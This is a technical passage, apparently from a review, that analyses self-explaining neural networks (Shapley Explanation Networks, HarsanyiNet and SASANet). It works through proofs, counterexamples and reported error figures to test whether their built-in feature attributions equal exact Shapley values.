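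The constant appears because each module's attributions sum to g(x) − g(r), not to g(x). Wang and colleagues leave it out of their proof, which is harmless because a constant does not change any marginal contribution. However, the constant makes the network output zero whenever the input equals the reference. A classifier then gives every class the same score, and a regression model needs an added constant if the reference case should have a nonzero prediction.

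The approach resembles L-Shapley, a post-hoc method that considers only coalitions of features close to the one it is explaining, such as neighbouring pixels. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies L-Shapley as biased because the model being explained may contain interactions beyond the neighbourhood. The shallow network does not have this bias because its architecture rules out interactions beyond the groups.

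That restriction also makes the shallow network a generalized additive model when k = 1 and an additive model with interactions of up to k features when k is larger. Ji and colleagues list several neural versions of the latter class. The module's formula can calculate exact Shapley values for any such model after training. The shallow network makes these values available during training, but it does not enlarge the set of functions whose Shapley values are practical to compute.

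### The interactions that small groups miss

A shallow network with k = 2 cannot represent the remaining term of the running example, 6x₁x₂x₃, however large its inner networks are. The proof uses the eight inputs in which every feature is 0 or 1. It sums a function's values at the inputs with an odd number of ones, then subtracts its values at the inputs with an even number. If the function ignores one of the three features, the result is zero, because two inputs that differ only in that feature have the same value, and one is added while the other is subtracted. Every pair function ignores a feature, so any sum of pair functions also gives zero. The running example gives (11 + 2) − (5 + 2) = 6.

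Errors at eight inputs must account for the total of 6, so any shallow network of pairs is wrong by at least 0.75 at one of them, even with an added constant. More data or longer training cannot lower this minimum.

Raising k to 3 would solve the problem here, but with three features that is just the original brute-force calculation. With 30 features, covering every group of four takes 27,405 modules and about 438,000 evaluations of inner networks. A designer can use fewer groups, but must then decide in advance which features can interact. Chen and colleagues criticise the shallow network for this limit, and HarsanyiNet is partly a response to it.

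### Feeding attributions into the next layer

The deep network stacks Shapley transforms. Its first layer computes attributions for the input features. Each later layer takes the previous layer's attributions as input and computes the Shapley values of a new function of them. The last layer's attributions sum to the prediction. Every layer keeps one slot per input feature, although a slot can hold many numbers. In the networks for Yeast and Breast Cancer, two tabular datasets with 8 and 30 features, each first-layer module outputs 25 numbers for every feature it handles.

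Wang and colleagues arrange the pairs in a butterfly pattern borrowed from the fast Fourier transform. With eight features, the first layer might pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the second might pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the third might pair 1 with 5 and 2 with 6. The other features are paired in the same way. The slot for feature 1 then depends on two features after one layer, four after two layers and all eight after three. The three layers take 12 modules. A shallow network with every pair of the eight features takes 28 modules and still misses all interactions among three or more features.

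For images, modules replace the matrix multiplication in a convolution. Each module takes a small patch of pixels and returns its outputs to the same positions, where the outputs of overlapping patches add up. Later layers space the pixels in a patch further apart to cover more of the picture. Every layer keeps the full grid, so the final attributions belong to pixels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers normalise the brightness so that a reference of zero means average brightness instead of black, which allows the black background to receive credit.

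In a deep network, the prediction loss also trains how each module divides its output, because later layers use each slot separately. In a shallow network, this division does not affect the prediction. Training a deep network favours whatever division helps later layers to predict, which need not be a good account of each feature's contribution.

### Only the sum and the zeros are guaranteed

Wang and colleagues prove that the deep network's explanations have two of the properties Lundberg and Lee require. The first is that the attributions sum to the output, which is true by definition because the network computes its output as that sum. The second, called missingness, is that a feature equal to its reference value receives zero attribution. The first layer's modules give such a feature zero, which is the reference value in every later layer, so those layers give it zero too.

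Missingness is weaker than nullity because it covers only features that equal their baselines. The deep network can violate both nullity and symmetry.

A network with three features is enough to break symmetry. Let every baseline be zero and let the first layer's function be x₁x₂ + x₃. Its attributions are z₁ = ½x₁x₂, z₂ = ½x₁x₂ and z₃ = x₃. Let the second layer's function be z₁ + z₂z₃, which gives z₁ to the first feature and ½z₂z₃ to each of the others. The whole network then computes ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂x₃. Shapley values split each interaction evenly among its features, so when every input is 1, x₁ and x₂ should each receive 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, and x₃ should receive 1/6. The second layer instead gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, respectively.

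| At the input (1, 1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Attributions the network reports | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley values of the whole function | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 1 |

Features x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in the whole function, but x₁ receives twice as much as x₂. The error arises because the second layer removes attributions rather than inputs. If x₂ is absent from the input, the product x₁x₂ disappears, so z₁, z₂ and the output are all zero. When the second layer treats feature 2 as absent, it sets z₂ to zero but keeps z₁ at 0.5, so the output is 0.5. No coalition of input features produces that combination of attributions, so the last layer's Shapley values are correct for a different game from the one the whole function defines.

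A deep network of pairs can also compute the running example exactly, including the term that a shallow network of pairs cannot represent. The first layer stays the same except for a second output, 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂. The second layer passes that output's attributions on unchanged and adds 12z₂z₃, which equals 6x₁x₂x₃. The network's attributions are 3.5, 4.5 and 3, whereas the Shapley values are 5.5, 3.5 and 2, so the network reverses the order of the two most important features. If the second layer adds 12z₁z₃ instead, the predictions are the same for every input, but the attributions become 6.5, 1.5 and 3. The deep network's attributions therefore depend on how its layers are connected, whereas baseline Shapley values depend only on the function, the input and the baseline.

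Nullity can fail even when the second layer is linear. Suppose the first layer's function is x₁ + x₁x₂ and the second layer subtracts the second attribution from the first. The interaction cancels, so the output is x₁. Feature 2 has no effect on this output, but at (1, 1) the network assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. The linearity result for shallow networks does not apply here because it covers only linear steps that treat all features the same way.

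The attributions remain exact if no layer before the last mixes features, because removing an attribution is then the same as removing the feature. However, such a network can only represent functions that a shallow one can also represent. Ji and colleagues list Shapley Explanation Networks as satisfying all four axioms, which is true of the shallow version but not the deep one.

Post-hoc methods that work through a network layer by layer have the same difficulty. Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP computes SHAP values for a trained network's simple components and combines them with a rule modelled on the chain rule. They describe the result as a fast approximation for the whole model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the method to chains that can include neural networks, trees and linear models, and also presents the propagated attributions as estimates.

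### How large the errors are in trained networks

Wang and colleagues measured attribution error as the sum of the absolute differences between the reported attributions and the reference Shapley values, divided by the number of features times the sum of the Shapley values. For classifiers, they averaged this over the classes, weighted by predicted probability. They calculated exact reference values for Yeast, which needs only 256 evaluations, and used KernelSHAP with 65,536 samples for the other datasets. The results below are averages over 50 trained networks each for Yeast and Breast Cancer, and 20 for a synthetic regression task with 16 features.

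| Network | Data | Built-in attributions | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Synthetic | 0.00000004 | 3.88 | 0.0041 |
| Shallow | Yeast | 0.0000002 | 0.516 | 0.0132 |
| Shallow | Breast Cancer | 0.00012 | 0.058 | 0.0224 |
| Deep | Synthetic | 0.0050 | 3.71 | 0.0049 |
| Deep | Yeast | 0.0504 | 0.307 | 0.0147 |
| Deep | Breast Cancer | 0.0167 | 0.120 | 0.0369 |

The shallow network's errors on the first two datasets are rounding errors, as expected from the proof. The larger error on Breast Cancer probably comes from the reference values, since even 65,536 samples cover only a tiny share of the possible coalitions of 30 features.

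The deep network's errors look small partly because the measure divides by the number of features. Without that division, the absolute errors add up to an average of about 40 per cent of the total being attributed for Yeast and 50 per cent for Breast Cancer. The same calculation gives a third for the three-feature counterexample. The averages for the two datasets may overstate the typical error, because the ratio becomes very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and the total is close to zero. On Yeast, the standard deviation of the original measure was 0.105, twice its mean, which suggests that a few large values strongly influenced the average.

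Another weakness of the measure is that the total can be negative, which makes the error negative and lets errors cancel in the average. This probably explains the results on untrained deep networks, where Wang and colleagues report a mean error of about 0.000001 with a standard deviation of 0.73. A mean that low would be impossible with so wide a spread if all 100 errors were positive. The untrained results are therefore poor evidence that the deep architecture is nearly exact.

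The synthetic task is also an easy test, because a network that fits its target well has almost no interactions to divide among the features. The target is the sum of the squares of 16 features plus the product of all 16, with noise. Each feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product is never larger than about 0.000015, far below the noise.

On the two real datasets, the built-in attributions were six to seven times as accurate as DeepSHAP applied to the same deep networks. KernelSHAP with 77 samples had less than a third of the built-in attributions' error on Yeast, but more than twice their error on Breast Cancer. With its default of roughly 2,100 samples, KernelSHAP was exact on Yeast and about four times as accurate as the built-in attributions on Breast Cancer. Wang and colleagues call the deep network's explanations comparable to those of post-hoc methods. That is fair if the post-hoc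 method uses little computation, but a user who needs accurate Shapley values for a deep network should still calculate them separately.

Chen and colleagues tested both networks with the original code to compare them with HarsanyiNet. For the shallow network, the root-mean-square error was below 0.000001 on all five datasets. For the deep network, it was 0.127 on Yeast, 0.239 on a dataset for detecting commercials in TV news, and 0.412 on census data. It was 0.409 on CIFAR-10 and 0.891 on MNIST, each the best of ten runs. For the images, the researchers picked 12 foreground positions at random, set all other positions to the baseline, and evaluated all 4,096 coalitions of the 12. These errors are in the units of each network's output, so they can't be compared with the ratios above or used to say which dataset is worst. Still, the deep network's errors are far from negligible on data with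 real interactions.

### Penalties on the attributions during training

Wang and colleagues tried two training penalties on the deep network's final attributions. The ℓ₁ penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and should make many of them zero. The ℓ∞ penalty is proportional to the largest absolute value and should spread the prediction over more features. They suggest the ℓ∞ penalty for security settings, where an attacker might take control of any single sensor.

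On Breast Cancer, the ℓ₁ penalty raised the sparsity score from 0.209 to 0.841 and left accuracy at 96.0 per cent. On Yeast, the score rose only from 0.003 to 0.004. The ℓ∞ penalty made the attributions more even on both datasets. Their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the absolute attributions divided by their mean, fell from 1.05 to 0.77 on Yeast and from 2.04 to 1.28 on Breast Cancer. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. The ℓ∞ penalty also doubled the sparsity score on Breast Cancer, to 0.429, although it is meant to involve more features.

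Because the attributions must sum to the output, the two penalties have unexpected effects. When all the attributions have the same sign, their absolute values sum to the size of the output, however the network divides it. The ℓ₁ penalty therefore discourages large outputs and contributions that oppose each other, but it doesn't directly favour a few large attributions over many small ones. This agrees with the MNIST pictures, in which the penalty almost eliminated negative contributions and shrank the rest. The ℓ∞ penalty acts on the largest attribution, which is smallest when every feature receives an equal share, so a strong penalty pushes the network towards the same equal split that makes an unconstrained additive explanation uninformative.

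In a shallow network, a penalty can change the attributions only by changing the function, because the attributions are exact. A deep network can also reduce the penalty by attributing the same output to different features. Suppose the first layer computes x₁x₂ and the second layer keeps only the first attribution. The output is ½x₁x₂, and at (1, 1) the network attributes 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley values are 0.25 each, and setting x₂ to its baseline would reduce the output to zero, so the explanation is sparse even though the function depends on both features. Wang and colleagues measured sparsity only on the reported attributions, so their results don't show how much the penalties changed which features the networks use.

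On MNIST, networks trained with either penalty often kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed pixels. The ℓ∞ penalty helped most when they removed the 50 or so highest-ranked pixels.

### Skipping features that have reached zero

By the same argument as for missingness, once all the numbers in a feature's slot are zero, they stay zero in every later layer. If this happens to every feature in a module's group, the module can only output zeros, so the network can skip it. The amount of computation saved depends on the input, because different features reach zero for different inputs. In practice few values are exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues treat anything below a threshold as zero, which may change the prediction slightly.

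They tested this on MNIST by setting the pixels with the smallest values in a layer to the reference, a few at a time. They could remove most of the values with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing values from an early layer reduced accuracy at least as much as removing them from a later one, because a pixel removed early stays at zero in every later layer. Networks trained with an ℓ₁ penalty lost the least accuracy, especially when the penalty applied to every layer rather than only the last. The researchers measured accuracy but left measuring the time saved to future work.

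The same property could help choose which features to group. Wang and colleagues propose starting with more modules than necessary and removing those whose inputs stay close to zero during training, beginning with the last layers so that early mistakes are easier to correct. They do not report testing this. A slot at zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant to the prediction, since an earlier layer may have passed its influence into another feature's slot, as in the example with ½x₁x₂.

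## Building a network from units that each encode one interaction

The deep Shapley Explanation Network does not give exact Shapley values because its later layers remove attributions instead of input features. HarsanyiNet is also deep, but each of its units (the numbers it computes between input and output) represents one interaction, which can involve any number of features. Chen and colleagues prove that the network's Shapley values can be computed from the values of its units in a single forward pass.

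### From dividends to Shapley values

The economist John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1963. A coalition's dividend is what it earns beyond the dividends of the smaller coalitions inside it. Write V(S) for v(S) − v(∅), and let L run over every coalition contained in S except S itself. The dividend of the empty coalition is zero, and the rest follow recursively:

I(S) = V(S) − Σ over all L ⊊ S of I(L).

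In the running example at (1, 1, 1), with baselines of zero, x₁ alone yields 2, so {x₁} has a dividend of 2. The other two features yield nothing alone, so their dividends are zero. Together x₁ and x₂ yield 5, and subtracting the dividend of {x₁} leaves a dividend of 3 for the pair. The pair x₁ and x₃ yields 2, all of it from x₁, and the pair x₂ and x₃ yields nothing, so both pairs have dividends of zero. All three features together yield 11, and subtracting the dividends of 2 and 3 leaves a dividend of 6 for {x₁, x₂, x₃}.

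By this definition, V(S) is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions inside S. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that the dividend is the only measure of interaction that is faithful in this sense. Because V is a sum of dividends, adding feature i to a coalition C changes the output by the sum of the dividends of all sets that consist of i and a subset of C, possibly empty. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this step to derive the Shapley value.

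The rest of the derivation is a matter of counting orders. As features join one at a time, the dividend of a set T appears when the last member of T arrives. Each member is last in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders, so

φᵢ = Σ over all T containing i of I(T) / |T|.

For the running example, this gives 5.5, 3.5 and 2, as before.

The formula saves no work for an ordinary network, because finding all the dividends still requires running the model on all 2ⁿ coalitions. HarsanyiNet avoids those runs because its units compute the dividends directly.

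### How a unit works

HarsanyiNet arranges its units in successive blocks. Each unit in the first block selects some input features as its children, and each later unit selects children from earlier blocks. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues allow children only from the block immediately before. Unit u then combines the values z_c of its children in three steps:

- g_u = Σ over children c of a_c z_c, a weighted sum with learned weights a_c;
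- h_u = g_u if every child is non-zero, and 0 otherwise;
- z_u = h_u if h_u is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The second step is an AND gate, and the third is the ReLU function found in most neural networks. If child c is an input feature, z_c is its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. A unit's feature set R_u is the union of its children's sets. In the first block, it is the set of children.

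Four units can represent the example's dividends, one for each of the three dividends and a helper used to build the last. In the first block, one unit has the child x₁, another has x₁ and x₂ with weights of ½, and the helper has x₃. A unit in the second block has the unit for {x₁, x₂} and the helper as children, also with weights of ½, so its feature set is {x₁, x₂, x₃}. At (1, 1, 1) all four units equal 1. With output weights of 2 for {x₁}, 3 for {x₁, x₂}, 6 for {x₁, x₂, x₃} and zero for the helper, the output is 11. Masking x₂ closes the gate for {x₁, x₂}, which closes the gate in the second block, so the output falls to 2.

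This network matches the example when every feature is 0 or 1, but not at other values, because each unit adds its children instead of multiplying them. The linear step in Chen and colleagues' equations has no constant term, so with the exact gate, doubling every feature's distance from its baseline doubles the output. The same change would quadruple a product such as x₁x₂. Adding a constant before the gate would remove this restriction, and the proof that the attributions are exact would still hold.

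### Reading the Shapley values off one forward pass

The proof requires that a unit depend only on the features in its set and that masking any of those features make the unit zero. The first condition holds because a unit receives only its children's values, which depend only on their own children. The second holds because masking feature i closes the gate of every first-block unit that has i as a child. Those units output zero and close the gates of their parents, and so on through the network.

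For a given input x, a unit therefore equals z_u(x) on every coalition that contains all of R_u, and zero on every other coalition. This is a unanimity game multiplied by z_u(x), so its only dividend is z_u(x), for the set R_u. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in all blocks:

v(x) = Σ over all u of w_u z_u(x).

By linearity, unit u adds w_u z_u(x) to the dividend of R_u. Dividing each dividend equally among its members gives

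φᵢ = Σ over all u with i in R_u of w_u z_u(x) / |R_u|.

The feature sets and weights are fixed after training, and the forward pass computes every z_u(x) anyway, so the only extra work is the final sum for each feature. Because unit outputs are never negative, the sign of w_u determines whether an interaction raises or lowers the network's output, and that sign is the same for every input.

The proof would fail if the output were a non-linear function of the units. For instance, squaring the sum of a unit for {x₁} and a unit for {x₂} would create an interaction between x₁ and x₂ that neither unit represents. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same effect in networks that update each node of a graph from its neighbours. When the final step was linear, interactions stayed within the neighbourhoods that the layers could reach. Replacing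 that step with a small non-linear network produced interactions beyond those neighbourhoods, although the two models performed about equally well.

### Training hard choices with gradients

Each possible child has a trainable score, and the unit selects the child if the score is positive. A small change in a score usually leaves the selection the same, so the score's true gradient is zero and training could not improve it. Chen and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the all-or-nothing selection in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in the backward pass. Because the forward pass leaves unselected children out entirely, features outside a unit's set have no influence on it even during training.

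The AND gate has the same problem, so Chen and colleagues instead multiply g_u by the geometric mean of tanh(γz_c) over the children, where γ is a positive constant and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. This assumes that the children are never negative, which the ReLU guarantees for units but not for tabular features below their baseline. They do not explain how the first block handles those features.

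The paper also does not state whether the network returns to the exact gate at inference. The Shapley values are exact either way, because tanh(0) = 0, so one child at zero still makes the whole unit zero. But the predictions could change a great deal. In the network that produced the MNIST attribution maps, γ was 0.05, so two children equal to 1 would open the smooth gate to only about 0.05. Switching to the exact gate would make that unit 20 times larger. The network therefore probably keeps the smooth gate after training.

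### How closely the attributions match

Chen and colleagues measured attribution error on three tabular datasets by calculating the Shapley values from every coalition, which is feasible because the data have at most 12 features. They ran FastSHAP and DeepSHAP on the same HarsanyiNets. The table shows root-mean-square errors.

| Data | HarsanyiNet | FastSHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.00000002 | 0.270 | 0.701 |
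| Yeast | 0.00000003 | 0.467 | 1.311 |
| TV news | 0.00000006 | 0.526 | 0.758 |

HarsanyiNet's errors are small enough to come from rounding alone, which supports both the proof and the implementation. The other two columns show how well those methods explain a HarsanyiNet, which may be harder for them to explain than an ordinary network. DeepSHAP, for example, relies on components simpler than an AND gate over many children. Sampling methods came much closer to the reference values, but usually needed thousands of model evaluations.

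For images, again with 12 sampled locations per picture, the errors were about 0.0000001 on MNIST and 0.00000007 on CIFAR-10. For HarsanyiNet, Chen and colleagues kept all other locations at their actual values and divided each interaction only among the sampled locations in its set. This test confirms that the gates work but does not directly check the attributions for the whole picture.

For whole images, the HarsanyiNet paper compared HarsanyiNet's attributions with estimates from random sampling. When the number of sampling iterations rose from 5,000 to 10,000, the difference fell from 0.017 to 0.012 on MNIST and from 0.007 to 0.004 on CIFAR-10. Doubling the iterations should reduce sampling noise by a factor of about 1.4, which almost exactly matches the drop on MNIST, so the remaining difference probably comes from the sampling estimates and not from HarsanyiNet.

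### The gate can create the interaction it divides

A unit with an exact gate and two children with weights of 1 outputs 4 at the input (1, 3) when the baselines are zero. Masking either feature makes the unit output zero, so each feature has a Shapley value of 2. Two separate units, one for each feature, also add up to 4, but the Shapley values are 1 and 3. Both networks make the same prediction for every input with two positive features, so prediction loss on such data can't be used to choose between them.

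Both sets of attributions are exact, but in the first network the interaction exists only because the gate closes when a feature is missing. With continuous features, real inputs rarely equal the baseline, so a first-block gate may almost never close during training. The choice of children can therefore determine the attributions while hardly affecting the predictions.

This matters most when the feature sets are large and the attributions approach an equal split. In the tabular networks, Chen and colleagues start each unit with ten children from the previous layer. The data have only 8 to 12 features, so at the start of training a second-block unit probably covers nearly all of them. Training can remove children, but Chen and colleagues do not report how large the sets are afterwards. Without those sizes, it is hard to tell how much of an attribution comes from what the network learned about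 a feature and how much from equal division.

With the exact gate, a feature that barely differs from its zero baseline can receive a large attribution that disappears when the feature equals zero. For example, the unit above outputs 1.001 at (0.001, 1) and attributes half of that to the first feature, but it outputs zero at (0, 1). The smooth gate removes this jump, though its output still changes steeply near zero. With γ = 100, the setting for tabular data, the unit outputs about 0.32 at (0.001, 1).

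For images, Chen and colleagues chose zero as the baseline because their early feature map passes through a ReLU, which makes zero a natural value for an absent location. On MNIST, this map is a 14 × 14 grid for images of 28 × 28 pixels. The convolution that produces the map lets one pixel affect several locations, so exact Shapley values for locations do not give exact values for pixels.

The attributions explain less when more of the processing happens before this map. For datasets of flower species and chest X-rays, Chen and colleagues took the map from the middle of VGG-16, a pretrained image classifier. In an extreme case, a deep network could do nearly all of the classification in producing the map, and HarsanyiNet could just add up one unit per location. Its attributions would still be exact, but they would not show how the pixels interact.

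### Are a few interactions enough?

HarsanyiNet doesn't limit how many features an interaction can involve, but it can represent at most one interaction per unit. The tabular networks have 300 units, so they can represent at most 300 of the 4,095 possible interactions among the 12 census features. In the image networks, all channels at a location share the same children, so a network with ten blocks of 512 × 16 × 16 neurons has about 1.3 million neurons but at most 2,560 distinct feature sets. These sets are the same for every input.

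Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough because ordinary networks use only a few interactions. They calculated all the dividends for several trained networks and found that most were close to zero. To keep this feasible for MNIST, they chose eight regions of each picture, which left 256 dividends to calculate.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper limit on the number of interactions whose strength exceeds a chosen threshold. The proof assumes that no interaction involves more than a certain number of features, that the average output rises as more features become available, and that the output doesn't fall too sharply when features are missing. The limit becomes much weaker if positive and negative interactions among the same number of features nearly cancel.

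Tests on three language models used ten words from each sentence, which gives 1,024 possible interactions. On average, 29 to 51 of them were more than 5 per cent as strong as the strongest interaction, while the theoretical limit averaged 184 to 293. The assumption about rising output held for 85 to 90 per cent of sentences. The remaining sentences had more interactions above this threshold, averaging 43 to 80 depending on the model, but these were still a small share of the 1,024. Interactions were therefore sparser than the theorem requires, and they were also sparse in sentences where it does not apply.

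Independent evidence partly supports this claim. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, examined three models with about 20 features each, which gives roughly a million dividends per input. A few thousand of these reproduced the model's outputs on masked inputs almost perfectly. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, but several times the number of units in a tabular HarsanyiNet, and each set of dividends describes only one input.

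A function that is sparse in some sense may still have many nonzero dividends. Ren and colleagues list several cases where the dividends are not sparse, including random noise, periodic functions and tests of whether a count is odd or even. Another example is an OR, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is present. An OR over ten binary features with baselines of zero has a dividend of 1 or −1 for each of its 1,023 non-empty feature sets. HarsanyiNet would need a unit for each set, even though every feature's Shapley value is 0.1 when all ten are present.

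Researchers have responded by changing how they represent interactions. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) separates out OR interactions to make the rest sparser. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) finds that its optimised interactions are sparser than the original dividends. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, agree that a few interactions often drive a model's output, but report that an earlier algorithm for finding the dividends failed in practice because the calculation amplifies noise. They instead use a Fourier transform, which describes the output in terms of whether an odd or even number of the features in a set are present.

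The most recent evidence from the group behind HarsanyiNet also uses a different representation, with both AND and OR interactions. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) searched for a combination of these interactions with the smallest total strength that matched every masked output within a small error. Depending on the model, they found an average of 10 to 79 strong interactions among 9 or 10 features. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. But the search favours sparse solutions, and they acknowledge that other representations are possible. Since HarsanyiNet has only AND gates, these results do not show that it could represent the same functions with equally few units.

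HarsanyiNet's feature sets are fixed, so different inputs also need to share interactions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 faces with glasses and 100 models of motorbikes, dividing each into nine labelled parts. The 100 most common interactions covered 83 per cent of the strong interactions in an average face and 69 per cent in an average motorbike. Sharing is likely to be harder for an image HarsanyiNet, because a fixed location in a photograph can show something different each time, unlike a labelled part such as an eye or a front wheel.

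The case for sparsity is convincing for small numbers of features, but it does not show that a few thousand fixed sets are enough for hundreds of image locations. HarsanyiNet's accuracy is better evidence of its capacity. It classified 89 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 20 per cent for the shallow Shapley Explanation Network.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) seeks exact values without restricting the network. It uses techniques for proving properties of neural networks to calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each Shapley value, then narrows them until they meet. The number of coalitions still grows exponentially, and the paper describes the method as a first step towards larger problems. Even before the bounds meet, they limit how far an estimate can be from the true value, a guarantee that sampling alone does not provide.

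## Distilling attributions from a model that reads features in sequence

HarsanyiNet and the shallow network of Wang and colleagues compute exact Shapley values, but their architectures limit the interactions they can represent. SASANet (Shapley Additive Self-Attributing Neural Network) has no such limit. Sun and colleagues train it to output its own Shapley values, so the accuracy of its attributions depends on how well that training works.

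Sun and colleagues divide the work between two modules. The first takes in the features one at a time, in a random order, and predicts how much each one adds. The second takes in all the features together and learns the average of those amounts over different orders. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The second module's outputs, plus a constant, sum to the final prediction. A simpler design would use one network whose attributions sum to its prediction, with a penalty for any gap between those attributions and the Shapley values of its outputs on subsets of features. Sun and colleagues decided against this because the prediction loss and the penalty can push the same parameters in conflicting directions.

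### A running prediction after every feature

When the feature in position k joins, the first module receives its value and the values of the k − 1 features before it. The module outputs a predicted marginal contribution, Δₖ. These contributions add up to a running prediction,

gₖ = φ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ,

where φ₀ is a constant that represents the average label and that Sun and colleagues compute in advance. For classification, the running prediction is in log-odds.

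The training loss compares the running prediction with the true label after every feature, and not only after the last. One of the test datasets, Income, has 39 features from a census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. After three features, the module must predict the person's income from those three alone. People who share the same three values can have different incomes, so the best prediction is the average label among them. For a subset S whose features join in the order O, the loss is

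L_v(x_S, O) = the average of ℓ(y′, g(x_S, O)) over all training cases (x′, y′) with x′_S = x_S,

where ℓ is an ordinary prediction loss, such as cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels. The program never has to search for the matching cases. Each case contributes its own label when its turn comes, and the averaging happens over the course of training.

The module uses attention to combine the earlier features. Attention can take any number of inputs and weight each of them. The module also receives position embeddings, which encode each feature's place in the order. Sun and colleagues added these embeddings because they help training converge. The embeddings also let the running prediction depend on the order in which the same features arrived, which matters for the proof.

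### Learning the average contribution

The second module outputs an attribution φᵢ(x) for each feature i. Its training targets are the first module's contributions. For a set D of sampled orders, the distillation loss for feature i is

L_s = the average over O in D of [φᵢ(x) − Δ(xᵢ, features before i in O)]².

The mean of a set of targets is the number with the smallest average squared distance to them. Suppose the first module has learned the coalition values of the running example, in which x₁ adds 2, 2, 5, 2, 11 and 11 over the six orders. The second module then minimises its loss for x₁ by outputting the mean of these contributions, 5.5, which is the Shapley value.

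These targets vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the position at which a feature joins. Once many features are known, for instance, one more may hardly change the prediction. Sun and colleagues therefore give the second module a separate output φᵢ,ₖ(x) for each feature i and position k, and train it only on orders in which i comes in position k:

L_s = the average over O in D of 1{Oₖ = i} × [φᵢ,ₖ(x) − Δ(xᵢ, features before i in O)]².

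The factor 1{Oₖ = i} equals 1 if feature i is in position k and 0 otherwise. The feature's attribution is the unweighted average of its outputs over all positions. In the running example, x₁ adds 2 when it comes first, 5 or 2 when it comes second, and 11 when it comes third. Its outputs for the three positions are 2, 3.5 and 11, which again average 5.5.

Separating the positions makes a small sample of orders more informative. If x₁ joins once in each position, the average of its three contributions has a standard deviation of 0.5. If three orders are drawn without that restriction, the standard deviation is about 2.3, because x₁ might come last in all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that separate outputs never increase the variance when each position has the same number of samples. The position-specific version also predicted somewhat more accurately in their experiments.

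### One random order per case

Sun and colleagues sample one feature order per case in each training step, although they could sample many. For a case with n features, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Run the first module along this order to get n contributions and n running predictions.
3. Run the second module on the complete input to get its n × n position-specific outputs.
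4. Compare every running prediction with the label, and every contribution with the second module's output for that feature and position.
5. Add the errors together and update both modules.

The combined loss for one case is

L(x, y, O) = Σₖ { λ_v [gₖ − y]² + λ_s [φ_{Oₖ,k}(x) − Δₖ]² },

where λ_v and λ_s are weights. Sun and colleagues print the label term as a squared error here, although they define it with cross-entropy for classification. Either version has its minimum at the average label, with cross-entropy expressing that average in log-odds.

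Each feature order provides targets for only n of the n² outputs, or 39 of 1,521 on Income. The rest get targets from other orders on later passes, and the network also generalizes from similar cases. Both loss weights are 1 on Higgs, a physics dataset, but λ_s is only 0.0001 on Income. The two modules share the layers that encode individual features, so a small λ_s probably keeps the distillation loss from disturbing the first module.

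After training, the second module alone produces both the prediction and its attributions. FastSHAP still uses the original classifier for predictions, whereas SASANet replaces the first module's prediction with the sum of the attributions. Only the first module trains directly on the labels, which affect the second module only through the first module's outputs.

### The convergence proof

The proof in Sun and colleagues starts by showing that the gradient of the distillation loss is zero when each attribution equals the mean of the feature's contributions in the sampled orders. If the sample contains M independent orders, this mean is approximately normally distributed around the mean over all orders, with variance σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the feature's contribution across orders.

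Next comes the sum. In any one order, the contributions add up to the first module's prediction minus φ₀. The averaged contributions therefore add up to its average prediction minus φ₀, and the final output is

f(x) = the average of g(x, O) over all orders O.

Sun and colleagues compare this to bagging, a standard technique that averages several models to make predictions more stable. The same equation holds for a subset x_S if the second module has also been trained this way on x_S.

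These averages are Shapley values only if the first module's prediction for every subset does not depend on the order of the features. In that case, averaging the predictions over orders changes nothing, so f(x_S) equals g(x_S). Each contribution Δ is then a marginal contribution to f, and its average over all orders is the Shapley value.

The last step is to show that training on labels produces this condition. For a given subset of features, the loss L_v is minimized by the average label of the matching cases, converted to log-odds for classification. That average depends on which features are known, not on the order in which they were revealed. A first module that minimizes this loss for every subset and every order therefore gives order-independent predictions.

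### Where a trained network departs from the proof

The proof assumes that both modules can represent any function they need, and that training reaches the minimum of both losses and covers enough feature orders. A real network meets none of these conditions exactly, and each failure has a different effect.

If the first module's predictions still depend on the order, the second module can learn its targets perfectly and still output the wrong Shapley values. Suppose φ₀ is zero and there are two features. In the order x₁, x₂, the first module predicts contributions of 4 and 4, for a total of 8. In the order x₂, x₁, it predicts 2 and 2, for a total of 4. The second module learns the averages, which are 3 for each feature, and predicts 6. The final output is 4 for x₁ alone and 2 for x₂ alone, so its Shapley values are 4 and 2, not 3 and 3. The learned attributions still sum to the prediction,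 so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

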